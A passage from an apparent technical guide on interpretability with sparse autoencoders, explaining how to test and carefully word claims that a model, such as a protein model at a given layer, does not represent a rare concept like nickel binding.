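Nobody has tested whether the same rule applies to proteins. If it did, a dictionary with 16,384 working features would have an even chance of including a concept that occurs at one residue in about 16,000. The nickel sites are six times rarer, so a dictionary would need about 100,000 working features for the same chance of including them.

Artificial data can't yet fill in the rare end of the curve. The features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark have base frequencies from 0.05% to 40%, so even the rarest is about 50 times more common than the nickel sites.

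### Following up a missing feature

Steps 5 to 8 help to explain why the target is missing:

| Follow-up | If it finds the target | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Wider dictionary | The first dictionary was probably too narrow | The target may be too rare for any width tested, or spread over several features |
| New seeds | The first run happened to learn other features | The miss isn't just bad luck in one run |
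| Training data with more examples of the target | The target was too rare in the original data | The SAE's design may be the limit, or this layer may lack the target |
| Probe on the activations | The model has the information, so the absence claim is false | A linear probe can't read the target at this layer |
| Probe on the reconstruction | The SAE preserves the target without giving it a recognisable feature | The SAE may have lost the target, if the probe on the activations succeeded |
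| Probe on the error | The error carries some of the target, and probably most of it if the probe on the reconstruction failed | The target is unlikely to be in the error in linear form |

According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), a new feature in a larger SAE may be a narrower combination of concepts that a smaller SAE already had, rather than a concept the smaller one lacked. A larger SAE also has more chances of an accidental match. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same width.

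They then tested the matched features on pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly is plain in one image and striped in the other. Widening the dictionary improved the matches but tended to make the features respond less reliably to the change. The equivalent test for a protein model would be to mutate the residues that bind the metal and check whether the feature stops activating.

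Extra training data can mislead in a similar way. If all the added nickel-binding proteins came from one family, the SAE might learn a feature for the family instead of the binding site. The added data should include close relatives that don't bind nickel. Training a small second SAE on the first one's errors can add features for such data with less compute than retraining the first.

The controls can't show how often a linear probe misses a concept, because a concept became a control only if a linear probe detected it. Estimating that rate requires some controls confirmed by another method, such as the model's own output, as when Claude names every London borough. The neutrino model's depth feature is also a reason to repeat the probes at other layers before making a claim about the whole model.

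### How many features recur between seeds

Changing the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights can change a large part of the inventory. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to break down the activations, not as an exhaustive list of what the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that often fewer than half of the features persist across seeds and advises researchers to report how many do alongside reconstruction loss.

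The share varies a lot with the model and the SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring if another SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs.

This average combines many features that recurred in nearly every run with a smaller group that recurred in almost none. If every feature had a 75% chance of appearing in each run, five runs would all miss a given feature only about once in a thousand times. Ten runs would still miss a feature with a 5% chance about 60% of the time. Unstable features were also active on fewer tokens than stable ones (0.18% compared with 0.44%), so a rare target is more likely to be unstable.

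Most unstable features seem to matter little individually. They often responded to fragments of words or punctuation, and removing them barely changed the reconstruction or the model's loss. But together they occupied a similar subspace in every run, which suggests that the SAEs were dividing the same part of the activation space in different ways. A target could therefore lack its own feature in one run even though that run's dictionary covers its direction.

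Gerasimov and colleagues also built SAEs from the features that recurred most often and found no apparent loss of explained variance. This is a sensible way to get a reproducible inventory, but it would tend to discard rare features, so someone testing a claim of absence should search the features from all the runs.

Importance doesn't guarantee that a feature will recur either. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In five models where PC1 held nearly all the variance, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run. Among 50 features chosen at random, 19 to 27 would have had no match.

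They trace this to PC1. An SAE can rebuild that direction from many different sets of features, and each run finds a different one. In the affected models, removing PC1 before training raised the share of recurring top-50 features to between 73% and 99.5%. Across the whole dictionary, the share stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain why the most important features are unstable but not why the rest are. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that an SAE's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible.

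### Why a benchmark score can't replace controls

Standard benchmark scores may be too unreliable to replace a set of controls, though reporting them would be much less work. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found serious problems with SAEBench, the most widely used suite. He trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

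Two of the tests did especially badly. One checks whether removing a few features removes one concept without damaging others, and the other checks whether it removes an unwanted association. At some settings, their scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAE worse. On artificial data with known features, the second test ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

The most reliable test is to train classifiers on a few SAE features at a time, using the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. When Chanin repeated this test on the same SAE with five features per task, the accuracy varied so little that a difference of 0.008 between two SAEs would be meaningful. A search for controls should use a similar test and repeat it to measure how much the results vary.

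A control can pass such a test easily even if no single entry in the inventory represents it well. In Chanin's artificial data, classifiers with 16 features were over 99% accurate for almost every SAE on concepts that the dictionary had room for, yet the average cosine similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones was only 0.56 to 0.79.

Partly random SAEs also do almost as well as fully trained ones on common tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs whose encoder or decoder stayed at or near its random starting values. They scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for detecting concepts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Anyone reporting a detection rate should therefore run the same search on a partly random SAE. If that search finds nearly as many controls, the detection rate is poor evidence that the inventory has learned the model's own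 concepts.

### Discovery and known targets

Peng and colleagues distinguish between tasks where the concept is an input, such as checking whether a text mentions dogs, and tasks where it is an output, such as finding which concepts predict whether people will click on a headline. They argue that the disappointing results for SAEs come from the first kind of task. In one comparison they cite, covering 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected concepts better than an SAE did. The successes come from the second kind, because probes can't be used to find concepts that nobody has named.

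Peng and colleagues don't rule out SAEs for known concepts, and they cite some recent positive results. Still, their distinction is a good guide to absence claims. A claim about nickel binding starts with a known concept, so a probe should be the main test wherever labelled examples exist. The inventory adds evidence about whether the SAE isolates the concept.

An SAE inventory doesn't prove a broader claim of absence, such as "this model has learned nothing dangerous". Finding some unexpected concepts doesn't show that there are no others, and no set of controls can resemble every possible target. An inventory is still useful for discovery because nobody can list every danger in advance, and it may well reveal one that no one would have thought to probe for.

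### Wording the claim

A well-worded absence claim specifies the concept, the layer and the search, and includes the miss rate for comparable controls. Its main conclusion should match the strongest test. If a probe finds nickel binding in the activations but no SAE feature matches it, the correct claim is about the SAE, namely that this inventory has no feature for nickel binding.

Suppose instead that the probes find nothing. After widening the dictionary, retraining with new seeds and adding data, the search now finds 18 of the 20 rarest controls but still no feature for nickel binding. A weak wording would be:

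> The model doesn't represent nickel binding, because none of the 16,384 features in its inventory has that label.

With invented figures for the probe, a well-supported wording would be:

> We found no evidence that layer 20 represents nickel binding in a form that a linear probe can read. On held-out protein families, a probe on the activations had an AUC of 0.51 (95% interval 0.46–0.56), and probes on the SAE's reconstruction and error did no better. In a blind search, we found no feature for nickel binding in SAEs with 16,384 and 131,072 features, trained with five seeds each on data that included extra metal-binding proteins. The same search found features for 18 of 20 similarly rare metal-binding sites that probes had confirmed in the model (miss rate 10%, 95% interval 3–30%). We did not test other layers or nonlinear probes.
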